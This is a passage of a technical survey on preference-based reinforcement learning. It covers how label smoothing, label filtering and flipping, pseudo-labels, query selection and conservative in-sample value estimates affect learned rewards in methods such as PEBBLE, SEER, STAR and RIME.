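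A critic trained on inaccurate rewards can also erase what the policy has already learned. After the exploration phase, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the critic, which then learns from a reward model trained on very few labels. When Cheng and colleagues made 30% of the labels wrong, performance fell sharply at this point on a two-legged and a four-legged walker.

To soften the change, they trained the reward model to predict the novelty reward during exploration, so they could keep the critic as well. With 10% wrong labels, this step alone raised the two-legged walker's score from 749 to 821, although scores varied by about 100 between runs. It made no clear difference on a button-pressing task.

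### Whether new labels reach the errors that matter

New comparisons can stop reward errors from growing if they cover the policy's current behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that they often don't, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. The usual selection methods choose clips expected to improve the reward model most overall, but these often show behaviour the agent has already abandoned. For example, once a simulated cheetah has learned to run, labelling clips of its earlier falls may improve the reward model's average accuracy without affecting the cheetah's current training.

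They first showed this in a small navigation task. An agent moved across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), in steps of at most 1 along each axis, and its true reward was the negative of its distance to the goal. It received only eight labels, each comparing two five-step segments. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick segments from areas the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster when only recent segments were selected.

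Their remedy, QPA, applies this approach to larger tasks. On most of them, it draws clips at random from the ten most recent episodes, while their PEBBLE baseline draws from up to 100. This is meant to reduce ε, the reward error on the policy's own behaviour. To reduce α, the critic's error, QPA takes half of the critic's training data from the same recent episodes while labels are still coming in. It also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs for training the reward model.

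The most controlled test changed only how PEBBLE chose clips for labelling. On two walker tasks and the running cheetah, the labelled behaviour became much more typical of the current policy, and returns improved considerably. With 100 labels on the cheetah, the full method scored 653 and PEBBLE scored 521, while SAC trained on the true reward scored 812. With 60 labels, the full method scored 529 and PEBBLE scored 301. On three robot-arm tasks, the full method's success rate was five to seven points higher than PEBBLE's, but results varied too much between the five runs to show a real difference.

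This helps explain why selecting comparisons by disagreement has a mixed record. Disagreement among reward models shows where the reward is uncertain, but not whether the policy will visit those regions. Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole replay memory, hoping to find better behaviour to reward, but performance fell.

Recent clips make the reward model accurate mainly around the current policy, so it may be a poor guide for a new agent that starts from scratch and passes through other states. In the navigation task, the learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which suited the policy that was training on it.

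Repeated querying corrects a reward error when the policy exploits the error, a clip shows the resulting behaviour, and the teacher can see what is wrong with it. The cheetah experiments gave few chances for this, since the teacher answered ten comparisons every 20,000 steps. Each comparison used two 50-step segments, so ten comparisons covered at most 1,000 steps, or 5% of the behaviour since the previous session. A budget of 100 labels runs out after about 200,000 steps, and policy training continues after that.

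On two four-legged tasks, QPA initially learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but stopped improving once the labels ended. When Hu and colleagues supplied more labels and spread them over all of training, QPA finished above SAC on one of the two tasks, four-legged running. They changed the number and timing of the labels together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. After the last label, new experience can still correct the critic's value estimates for untried actions, but the reward model stays fixed and the policy keeps optimising against its remaining errors.

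## Smoothing every preference label by a fixed amount

The label (1, 0) sets the target probability at 1, which the sigmoid reaches only at an infinite reward gap. To limit overfitting, SEER and STAR use label smoothing, which moves a small amount of probability ε from the winning clip to the losing one, so the label becomes (1 − ε, ε). With ε = 0.05, the target is a 95% probability that the judge prefers the winning clip.

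If the winner leads by a gap Δ, the cross-entropy loss is now

$$L_\varepsilon(\Delta) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) - \varepsilon \log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\Delta) = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + \varepsilon\Delta$$

The last expression is the old loss plus a charge of ε for every unit of gap. Its derivative is

$$\frac{dL_\varepsilon}{d\Delta} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

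This is negative while the predicted probability is below 1 − ε and positive above it. Training therefore widens a small gap and narrows a large one, and the loss is lowest at

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For the cheetah that ran at 6 m/s in one clip and 4 m/s in the other, the smoothed loss with ε = 0.05 is 0.36 at a gap of 1, falls to 0.20 at a gap of 2.94, and rises to 0.50 at a gap of 10. Without smoothing, the gap of 10 would have the lowest loss of the three, about 0.00005.

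| Smoothing amount ε | Target probability | Best gap | Average lead per step over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite (100 with the tanh bound) | 2 with the tanh bound |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.028 |

Raising the smoothing from 0 to 0.01 lowers the best gap from infinity to 4.60, while a further tenfold increase only halves it. For comparison, the cheetah's true reward is 0.059 higher per step for a clip that is 0.59 m/s faster.

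Smoothing penalizes wide gaps only weakly, because the derivative never exceeds ε, however wide the gap becomes. At ε = 0.05, the pull back towards the best gap is at most about a twentieth as strong as the push on a badly misranked pair. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gets a finite optimum for language reward models without smoothing the labels, by adding a penalty based on the divergence between probability distributions. As the predicted probability P approaches 1, the pull from that penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − P), while the pull from smoothing levels off.

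### The same formula in SEER and STAR

In SEER, Bai and colleagues replace the winner's label with (1 − λ, λ) and leave ties at (0.5, 0.5). In STAR, Bai and colleagues write the rule as

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(1-y)$$

and call it preference margin regularization. Putting in (1, 0) gives (1 − ε, ε), and putting in (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5) back, so this is SEER's rule with a different letter. The hyperparameter tables list 0.05 for both methods. STAR adds the derivation of the best gap, where SEER had argued only that an infinite gap is infeasible and that aiming for it can harm the reward model.

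The new name is a little misleading. In classifiers such as support vector machines, a margin is a minimum separation, and training pushes examples at least that far apart. STAR's margin also discourages gaps that are too wide. (Anyone reimplementing STAR should note that its pseudocode still points to the unsmoothed loss. This looks like a slip, since the main text and the overview diagram both use a bounded objective.)

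The cap that Bai and colleagues describe on the gap between preferred and rejected segments holds for a pair on its own, but not for a set of linked comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers segment A to B, B to C, and A to C. A's lead over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so the three gaps can't all be 2.94. The total smoothed loss is lowest when A leads B by 2.31, B leads C by 2.31, and A leads C by 4.62. If the judge never compares A with C directly, A's lead over C grows to 5.89.

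This is probably a strength, because differences across many comparisons can still add up to a large gap, while a clip with only one comparison ends up 2.94 above or below its partner. Without smoothing, all these gaps would be infinite.

A fixed ε also smooths close and clear comparisons equally. With a perfect scripted teacher, the target is 95% whether the pair is 5.01 m/s against 5.00 m/s or 6 m/s against 4 m/s. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are 51% for the first pair and 99.995% for the second, so the 95% target is far too confident for the close pair and slightly too cautious for the clear one.

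The close pair matters more because fitting it encourages the reward model to use accidental features. Suppose the model relies only on forward speed and has fitted the clear pair to a gap of about 3. The close pair then has a gap of only 0.015. The derivative for that pair is −0.45 with smoothing and −0.50 without, so training still pushes almost as hard to separate the two clips by some other difference, such as the angle of a leg. Smoothing removes that pressure only once the gap reaches 2.94. Using the data to choose how much to soften each label would address the problem more directly.

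Nor does smoothing settle which steps earned the label, since the loss still depends only on the sum over the segment.

### What smoothing does to one unlucky answer

The three-armed bandit of Zhu and colleagues illustrates the effect of smoothing. When the single comparison of arm 1 with arm 3 goes the wrong way, the unsmoothed fit puts arm 3 infinitely far ahead.

With ε = 0.05, arm 3's lead falls to 2.94. The fitted model now predicts that arm 3 would beat arm 1 in 95% of new comparisons, although the true figure is 27%. This prediction is still bad, but its expected loss on that pair exceeds the best possible loss by about 1.6, whereas the excess was infinite without smoothing. Smoothing therefore removes the arbitrarily large loss in their theorem.

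Arm 3 still ranks first after smoothing, so the agent still makes the bad decision to choose it, with the same probability of 0.27 as before.

Smoothing makes the fit to the thousand comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2 slightly less accurate. Arm 1 wins about 73.1% of them, which corresponds to the correct gap of 1. Smoothing converts a winning share p into (1 − 2ε)p + ε, so 73.1% becomes 70.8%, and the best-fitting gap shrinks to log(0.708/0.292), or about 0.89.

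A larger ε would not help. At ε = 0.25, arm 3's mistaken lead is 1.10 and arm 1's lead over arm 2 is 0.47. For any ε below 0.5, the formula moves every winning share towards one half but not past it, so the single answer still determines the order of arms 1 and 3. The formula doesn't depend on the number of comparisons behind a share. Early stopping did better in this example because, after one training step, a thousand labels had moved the rewards much further than one label had.

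Smoothing also shrinks larger gaps more. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and ε = 0.05, true gaps of 3, 5 and 10 become 2.28, 2.82 and 2.94, so a strong preference is hard to distinguish from an overwhelming one. More labels reduce ordinary overfitting but not this bias, so the best ε should fall as the number of labels grows.

The bandit is a harsh test because only the order of the rewards matters. An agent that acts over many steps also trades rewards against each other, so the size of a mistake matters too. Suppose a misleading label gives the cheetah a bonus for lurching, which slows it down. The reward lost through lower speed may outweigh a bonus of 0.06 per step, but almost certainly won't outweigh one close to the tanh limit. Uniform smoothing can thus limit the damage from a misleading comparison, but it cannot correct a wrong preference.

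### Noise in the prediction instead of the label

An older technique looks almost identical. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Their reason was that people make some errors however large the difference between two clips, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry model has the error rate fall to zero. They applied the assumption to the model's prediction and left the label alone:

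$$P' = 0.9\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) + 0.05$$

The predicted probability P′ now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. For a label of (1, 0), the loss is −log P′, which keeps falling towards 0.051 as the gap widens, so the best gap is still infinite. But if the reward model is confident that the losing clip is better, the loss now levels off at about 3.0, and the label has almost no effect on training.

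The table compares the three losses for a clip that won its comparison. A gap of −10 means that the reward model strongly favours the other clip. The push is the size of the loss's derivative at that gap.

| Training loss | Loss at gap −10 | Push at gap −10 | Loss at gap 2.94 | Loss at gap 10 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.00005 | infinite |
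| Smoothed label, ε = 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.500 | 2.94 |
| 10% random answers in the prediction | 3.0 | 0.0008 | 0.100 | 0.051 | infinite |

Label smoothing and including noise in the prediction address different problems. Smoothing keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident on labels it already fits, but a wrong label retains 95% of its influence. Including noise in the prediction helps keep the model from fitting a wrong label that contradicts a well-established pattern, but it doesn't stop the reward gaps on the remaining labels from growing.

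Smoothing and the noisy prediction move a well-sampled gap in opposite directions. If arm 1 wins 73.1% of its comparisons with arm 2 and a tenth of the answers are random, arm 1 must win more than 73.1% of the non-random ones. The noisy prediction corrects for this and raises the gap to 1.13, while smoothing lowers it to 0.89. For the single unlucky comparison with arm 3, the noisy prediction still gives an infinite gap in the wrong direction, because no other data contradict it.

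It is unclear how much the assumption helped in practice. Christiano and colleagues introduced it as one of several changes they had found helpful in early experiments, but none of the six variations in their ablation study removes it.

Later work conflated the two ideas. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues smoothed the label y to 0.9y + 0.05 and said they were following Christiano and colleagues and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018). But Christiano and colleagues had applied the 0.9 and the 0.05 to the prediction. The reward model loss that Ibarz and colleagues write out is plain cross-entropy. They list adaptive regularisation, random noise on the input and a penalty on large outputs as ways to prevent overfitting on a few thousand pairs of clips.

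### Conflicting tests

B-Pref's formula gives (0.95, 0.05) for a clear preference and leaves ties unchanged, so SEER and STAR later adopted the same smoothing at the same strength. Lee and colleagues tested it with PEBBLE on the two-legged walker, using 500 labels from a scripted teacher that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The gains were marginal over five runs, and they concluded that smoothing was not effective against corrupted labels. They suggested that future work study techniques such as flipping labels and penalising large weights.

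Bai and colleagues found that smoothing helped much more in STAR. Performance improved noticeably at ε = 0.01 but suffered at very large values, which they attribute to estimation bias. The best values were larger for the running cheetah and button-pressing tasks, with 100 labels each, than for the four-legged walker, with 1,000, and the sweeping task, with 4,000. Removing smoothing from the full method lowered the score on all three tasks where they tested this.

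| | B-Pref's test | STAR's sweep over ε |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | wrong 10% of the time | always right |
| Tasks | two-legged walker | several, including running, four-legged walking, button pressing and sweeping |
| Labels | 500 | 100 to 4,000 |
| Agent | PEBBLE, built on SAC | TD3 with conservative policy regularisation |
| Smoothing | 0.05 only | a range of values |
| Finding | marginal gains | gains from 0.01, harm from large values |

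The most likely explanation is that the two papers used different teachers. B-Pref tested whether smoothing corrects for wrong labels. The derivatives above suggest that it shouldn't help much, since it reduces the gradient from a wrong label by only a twentieth. STAR tested whether smoothing helps when every label is right and overconfidence is the only problem.

A teacher's random errors also smooth the labels. If the teacher flips 10% of its answers, the average label for a set of similar pairs is already (0.9, 0.1), for which the best gap is 2.20. Smoothing by a further 0.05 changes the average to (0.86, 0.14) and the best gap to 1.82. This is a small change compared with the drop from infinity to 2.94 that the same smoothing causes with a perfect teacher. This applies only if the reward model has to treat similar pairs alike. If it can memorise each of the 500 answers separately, training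 still pushes the gaps for the flipped answers towards infinity, and smoothing has a larger effect.

The number of labels may also matter. The walker in B-Pref had 500, while STAR's main experiments used 200 for the same robot and 100 for the cheetah. More labels leave less overfitting to remove, although smoothing still helped on the four-legged walker and the sweeping task with 1,000 labels or more. Lee and colleagues report smoothing results only for the teacher that makes mistakes. Running the same walker with 500 correct labels would have separated the effect of the teacher's mistakes from the effect of the number of labels.

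STAR's finding that less smoothing is needed with more labels agrees with the bias calculation, but Bai and colleagues had described a similar pattern in the SEER paper in terms of difficulty, with a smaller λ working better on harder tasks. Separating the two explanations would require testing a range of ε values at several label budgets on one task. The STAR experiments did vary the number of labels on the walker task, but to compare methods.

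The agents also differ, and they may respond differently to the scale of the rewards. A gap of 2.94 means much smaller rewards than a gap near the tanh limit. Ibarz and colleagues found deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to reward scale, and rescaled their learned rewards every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they chose by experiment. STAR's policy regularisation also depends on the scale of the action values. Some of the benefit of smoothing in STAR might therefore come from smaller rewards that suit the rest of the algorithm rather than from a better ranking of behaviour. The ablations in the two papers give returns and success rates but not the size of the learned gaps, so they can't rule this out.

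Reports on language reward models are also mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that both label smoothing and label flipping reduced the harm from noisy preferences, which is hard to reconcile with B-Pref's result. It also found that when a model was trained on only the strongest preferences, it learned surface patterns while its training loss fell rapidly to zero. Smoothing at 0.05 would at least keep that loss from falling below 0.20. *GRAM* (2025) calls label smoothing critical for training its reward models, but cites earlier work in which smoothing sometimes made language models worse. Language reward models are pretrained and far larger than a robot's reward model, so these results are weak evidence of how much smoothing helps a small network with 100 labels.

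The most direct evidence that smoothing improves the learned reward itself is in STAR's plots, where the smoothed model followed the true reward more closely than the unsmoothed one. Bai and colleagues normalised the learned rewards before plotting, so a difference in scale cannot explain this. However, they do not report the size of the error, and the plots show behaviour from a policy trained with STAR. If the unsmoothed model came from a separate run, it was trained on labels for somewhat different behaviour, which would put it at a disadvantage.

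Lee and colleagues made the same kind of plot for PEBBLE with a perfect teacher and no smoothing. They judged the learned reward reasonably well aligned with the true one. They mostly used more labels, from 500 to 2,000 for walking robots and 10,000 or 20,000 for robot arms. This fits the view that smoothing matters most when labels are scarce, but the two sets of plots come from different tasks and training runs, and both were judged by eye.

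## Softening or correcting labels according to the data

Uniform smoothing gives the same 95% target to a label that a thousand others support and to one that has no such support. Several methods instead adjust each pair's label individually, since the data often show which labels deserve less confidence.

### Moving labels towards the model's own predictions

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing for problems like their three-armed bandit, where a single unlucky comparison can decide the outcome. The algorithm repeats two steps:

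1. Train the reward model for one pass through the data on the current labels. On the first pass, these are the recorded answers, 1 or 0.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the updated model's prediction.

Let y be the current label of a comparison, meaning the target probability that the first option wins, and let P be the model's predicted probability. With θ for the model's weights, the two updates are

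$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta, y), \qquad y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta P$$

Here α is the learning rate and β controls how fast the labels move. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 for neural networks. If the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance, its label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model gives it only a 20% chance, the label falls to 0.44, which favours the other option in the next pass.

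A rare comparison barely moves the reward because its label softens before it has much effect. In a bandit with n comparisons, each comparison changes the rewards of its two arms by (α/n)(y − P) per step, while its label y changes by β(P − y), where P is the model's predicted preference probability and α and β are step sizes. Both changes are proportional to the gap between y and P, so the comparison's total effect on each reward is α/(βn) times the net change in its label. That net change is at most 1, so one comparison can shift an arm's reward by at most about α/(βn) over training.

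Zhu and colleagues chose α = 0.01 and β = 0.001 for their bandit experiments. With these values and the 1,001 comparisons of the three-armed example, the limit is 0.01 for the single comparison and 10 for the other thousand together. If the single comparison wrongly favours arm 3, the rewards settle under the two updates at about 0.40 for arm 1, −0.40 for arm 2 and 0.006 for arm 3, so the agent correctly chooses arm 1. The wrong label initially gave arm 1 no chance of beating arm 3, but the updates raise that chance to 60%. They also shrink arm 1's lead over arm 2 to 0.80, when the correct lead is 1. A larger α/β would reduce the shrinkage but give the single comparison more influence.

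(Zhu and colleagues also prove that all rewards eventually become equal if training continues, which would make the useful result temporary. But their proof uses one shared label variable for each pair of arms, which moves the labels of lost comparisons towards 1 − P instead of P. Under the updates above, training stops changing the rewards once every label matches its prediction.)

They compare iterative data smoothing to a pessimistic estimator, which subtracts the width of a confidence interval from each fitted reward. Arms with few comparisons have wide intervals, so the agent is less likely to choose them. Iterative data smoothing has a similar effect, but it leaves a rarely compared arm near its starting value instead of pushing it down. In the example, arm 3 ends up above arm 2, although both are worth 0. If every frequently compared arm were worse than average, the agent would still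 pick the rarely compared one.

In the bandit experiment, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, the loss on new comparisons eventually rose for both the ordinary fit and the pessimistic one. With iterative data smoothing, the loss kept falling and the resulting policy reached the highest reward. These results come from a single run. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic estimator did badly because the rewards had no bound.

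Zhu and colleagues tested iterative data smoothing on language reward models, using a 6-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Smoothing kept lowering the loss on new comparisons after ordinary training had begun to overfit. They then trained a small language model on each learned reward. With ordinary reward training, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with smoothed labels it kept rising. On a second dataset, of text summaries, ordinary training reduced the reward model's accuracy only slightly, but the policies still differed clearly in true reward.

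Self-training can also entrench an error. If the reward model has learned to favour fast joint movement, it will predict the wrong label for a clip of a spinning arm, and the second step will soften the correct label that could have fixed the mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that a bad label update could hurt the model, so after every pass they used a large validation set to restore the best checkpoint. A robot with 100 labels has too few to set any aside for validation. Nearly every clip in such a small set also appears only once, so which labels count as rare depends on which clips the network treats as similar.

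### Wrong labels need a different remedy

Limiting the reward gap is enough for an overfitted correct label, but a wrong label has to be removed or reversed. The two also differ in training loss, which is very low for an overfitted label and high for a wrong label that contradicts the rest of the data.

Wrong labels can greatly reduce performance, as Lee and colleagues found with B-Pref's error-prone teachers. Cheng and colleagues report that PEBBLE scored 877 on the two-legged walker with a perfect teacher, 749 when 10% of 500 labels were wrong, and 431 when 30% of 1,000 labels were wrong.

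Their method, RIME, uses the loss to find suspect labels. Suppose the reward model fits every correct label with a loss of at most ρ. It then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a flipped label has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ) and a loss of at least

$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, this threshold is 2.35, and the model assigns a probability below 9.5% to any label with a higher loss. Correct labels for new behaviour can also have a high loss, so Cheng and colleagues raise the threshold by three standard deviations of the losses at first and by one later. RIME leaves out labels whose loss is above the raised threshold. If the loss exceeds 3 log 10, or 6.9, the model assigns the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand, and RIME trains on the opposite answer instead.

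Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other remedies when 30% of labels were wrong:

| Method | Two-legged walker, return | Four-legged walker, return | Button press, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with labels smoothed to (0.95, 0.05) | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of labels, highest loss first | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
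| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Fixed smoothing hardly helped, as in B-Pref's test. Dropping the labels with the highest loss did much better and matched RIME on the four-legged walker. Scores varied widely between runs, by around 140 to 250 points for these two methods on the walkers.

RIME needs enough good labels to detect the bad ones. The experiments in the table used from 1,000 labels for the two-legged walker to 80,000 for the hammer. With only 500 labels on the walker, RIME's score fell from 909 when 10% of the labels were wrong to 493 when 30% were. RIME also needs a reasonable reward model from the start. Without the initial training on the novelty reward, filtering and flipping labels scored only 457 on the walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors, barely above plain PEBBLE.

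A small test with people went better than one would expect from these numbers. Five students with no robotics background gave 100 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, but the robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

With a perfect teacher, every flip is a mistake. If the model is almost certain that the spinning arm is good and the teacher votes against it, RIME could flip the most useful label in the set. This doesn't seem to have hurt RIME much. With correct labels, it scored 959 to PEBBLE's 877 on the two-legged walker and 678 to 620 on the four-legged one, although its better starting point may explain part of the gain. In the online benchmarks for SEER and STAR, overfitting occurs without wrong labels, so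 limiting the gap suits that problem better.

### Adding labels for pairs that nobody compared

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's predictions to label new pairs of segments. The replay memory can supply any number of unlabelled pairs. If the model gives one segment more than a 99% chance of winning, the method labels that segment the winner and trains on the label as if a judge had given it. For the cheetah and two of the robot-arm tasks, the threshold is 99.9%. Each training batch contains four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, though many of the unlabelled pairs fail the threshold.

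SURF also crops both segments in a pair to the same shorter length, with a separate random starting point for each, and keeps the original label. This is reasonable for a cheetah running steadily, but riskier when one segment was preferred because of something in its last ten steps, which the shorter clip may leave out.

On the window-opening task, SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward after 400 comparisons. PEBBLE was far behind with 400 and had needed 2,500 in its original paper. On the two-legged walker with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone, and combining them worked best. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the threshold to 95% made results worse. Using seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one also made them worse, which Park and colleagues think happened because the model overfit to the unlabelled data.

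All these results used a teacher that made no labeling errors. When Cheng and colleagues averaged scores over five error rates, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on both the two-legged walker (211 versus 692) and the cheetah (341 versus 605). This is probably because a reward model trained on wrong labels repeats its mistakes when it labels new pairs.

SURF's pseudo-labels also conflict with label smoothing. The 99% confidence threshold requires a reward gap of 4.60, but with smoothing of ε = 0.05, a gap of 2.94 minimizes the loss for an isolated pair. Few pairs would pass the threshold, so combining the two methods would require a lower threshold or less smoothing.

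Labels can also come from another task. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) matches clips from a new robot-arm task to clips from an old one by comparing the distances between clips within each task. The label for a new pair is a weighted average of the labels of the matching old pairs, so it is soft when the old labels disagree.

### Marking close pairs as ties

The simplest way to choose which labels to soften is to let the teacher say that two segments are about equally good. B-Pref includes a teacher that answers (0.5, 0.5) when the true rewards of two segments differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward per segment. For a cheetah that averages 5 m/s, a difference in speed of less than 0.5 m/s counts as a tie.

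On the four-legged walker, the harder of B-Pref's two walking tasks, this teacher produced better agents than the perfect one. Lee and colleagues call the result interesting but don't explain it. A plausible explanation is that a forced choice between near-equal clips trains the reward model to rely on accidental differences between them. With the label (0.5, 0.5), the loss is lowest when the model scores both clips equally, so the model is penalised for using those differences.

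Cheng and colleagues later got mostly similar results. On the four-legged walker, PEBBLE scored 743 with ties and 620 without, and RIME scored 784 with ties and 678 without. Meta-Reward-Net showed no gain, scoring 667 with ties and 683 without. These are averages of five runs, and PEBBLE's scores varied by 107 with ties and 194 without. PEBBLE also scored 776 with a teacher that skipped a pair only when both clips were very poor. Ties can't explain that gain, so some of the differences may be chance.

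The scripted teacher in SEER and STAR compares exact reward sums, so it rarely declares a tie. A person who could answer "about the same" would provide tie labels with no extra effort.

### Evidence from language models

Language-model datasets contain many more comparisons, but people often disagree about which answer is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, and averaged the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response had the higher average reward, even though the models had trained on the opposite label. GPT-4's choice matched the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gaps in favour of the label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the largest gaps against it.

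Models trained only on the most suspect fifth of the data did worse than chance, and flipping those labels made the data useful. One of the paper's combined methods smooths a label only when the ten models collectively disagree with it. According to the paper, flipping and smoothing work if the noisy pairs can be identified accurately, which may explain why uniform smoothing did so little in B-Pref. The paper also found gains from an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap between the two rewards when the models' preference is stronger. The margin worked particularly well with soft labels on the strongest preferences.

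*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find labels that contradict similar examples. The method matches scored responses to the model's predictions for similar texts. Only a fraction of the data has to find a match, so training leaves out examples whose scores conflict with those of their neighbours. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. An automatic detector flagged 1.4% of labels in one dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a third. A figure near 50% probably reflects how hard some labels are to predict as well as how many are wrong.

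Tests of these methods often use artificial errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly swapping a fixed share of labels as the standard procedure, and RIME's scripted teacher also swaps labels this way. Random swaps affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an obvious pair is easy to detect because its loss is high. People probably make more of their mistakes on close pairs, where errors are harder to detect from the loss but also do less harm. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes a loss that lets the chance of a flipped label vary by pair. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also includes social biases among the causes of wrong labels. If most judges share a bias, their labels agree with one another, and a filter for contradictory labels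 will keep them.

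## Computing conservative action values from stored experience

Better labels improve the reward model, but the critic still has to guess the values of actions the agent has never tried, and training favours the guesses that are too high. SEER and STAR therefore compute a second set of action values, written Q̂, from the replay memory alone. The ordinary update looks ahead to the next action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent has ever taken it. The in-sample update for Q̂ looks ahead only to actions that the agent took in the next state:

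$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ taken in } s'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a step earns no reward and leads to a state where the agent has tried only one action, worth 0.5. The critic has no data on a second action there and wrongly estimates its value as 3. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and the in-sample target is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If the second action is worth no more than 0.5, the in-sample target is correct.

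But the second action's true value might be 2. The correct target would then be 1.98, making the in-sample target 1.485 too low and the ordinary one only 0.99 too high. An agent that gathers its own data can correct the in-sample error by trying the action, after which Q̂ includes it. But an agent guided only by Q̂ has no reason to try it, which is one argument for also keeping the ordinary critic, as SEER and STAR do.

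More training does not remove the ordinary critic's error. *Exploiting the Replay Memory Before Exploring the Environment* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example that has two states and two actions. Every reward is 0, so every action is worth 0, and the replay memory lacks one of the second state's actions. If the critic's initial estimate for that action is 1, no stored transition corrects it, and the estimates for actions leading to the second state settle at 0.99. The in-sample update gives 0 from any initial estimates.

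The same thing happened with neural networks on a 4 × 12 grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. One fixed memory contained the best action in every state but lacked some of the worse ones. The in-sample network learned the best route from it, while the ordinary network overestimated most values and chose wrong actions in some states.

### The replay memory as a graph

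For tasks with a limited set of actions, Bai and colleagues store the replay memory as a graph. Their test tasks include Sokoban, a puzzle with eight possible actions in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Each node of the graph holds a state, the actions the agent has taken there, and their current values. Each edge holds a recorded transition, its learned reward, and the number of times the transition has occurred. A hash table finds any node or edge in constant time.

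The algorithm maintains the graph while the agent trains:

1. After each step, it adds the new transition as an edge with a count of 1 and a value of 0. If the edge already exists, it raises the count by 1.
2. It samples a batch of states (32 in the published settings), in reverse order, and updates the values of the actions recorded there.
3. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the reward on every edge.

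The same action may lead to different states on different occasions, so the update averages over the recorded outcomes:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ taken in } s'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big], \qquad \hat p(s'|s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} N(s,a,s'')}$$

N is the count on the edge. If an unrewarded action led three times to a state worth 1 and once to a state worth 0, its value is 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74.

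Updating in reverse order saves a lot of computation when rewards come late. In a recorded run of 50 steps where the only reward is 1, at the last step, updating from first to last changes only the last value on the first pass, and the reward takes 50 passes to affect the first step's value. Updating from last to first gives the first step its correct value of 0.99⁴⁹, or 0.61, in one pass.

Bai and colleagues took the graph from earlier work on replay memories. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) also used Sokoban, along with the MiniGrid navigation tasks, because both require reaching a goal state. A closer forerunner is CEER, which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Replay Memory as An Empirical MDP* (2023). CEER solves the replay memory as if it were the whole environment and uses the resulting values to regularise an ordinary learner. Hongming Zhang and Bo Xu, who co-wrote that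 paper, later worked on SEER and STAR.

A graph is only useful if different runs pass through the same states. If every state occurs only once, each has a single recorded action, so the maximum is taken over one value and Q̂ is just the sum of discounted rewards along each run. In CEER, Zhang and colleagues defined a "memory density" to measure the quality of the stored data and found that it correlated strongly with the improvement in performance. They also reported that Q̂ helped at low density by steering the agent away from "suicidal actions". But in a 2024 paper, a largely overlapping team described CEER as effective only when the graph is dense.

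Density could be a problem for SEER too. Its Sokoban tasks generate a new room for every episode, so a state from one episode may never come up in another. Repeats are less likely in a 7 × 7 room with two boxes, which allows far more layouts than a 5 × 5 room with one box.

### From single states to a network

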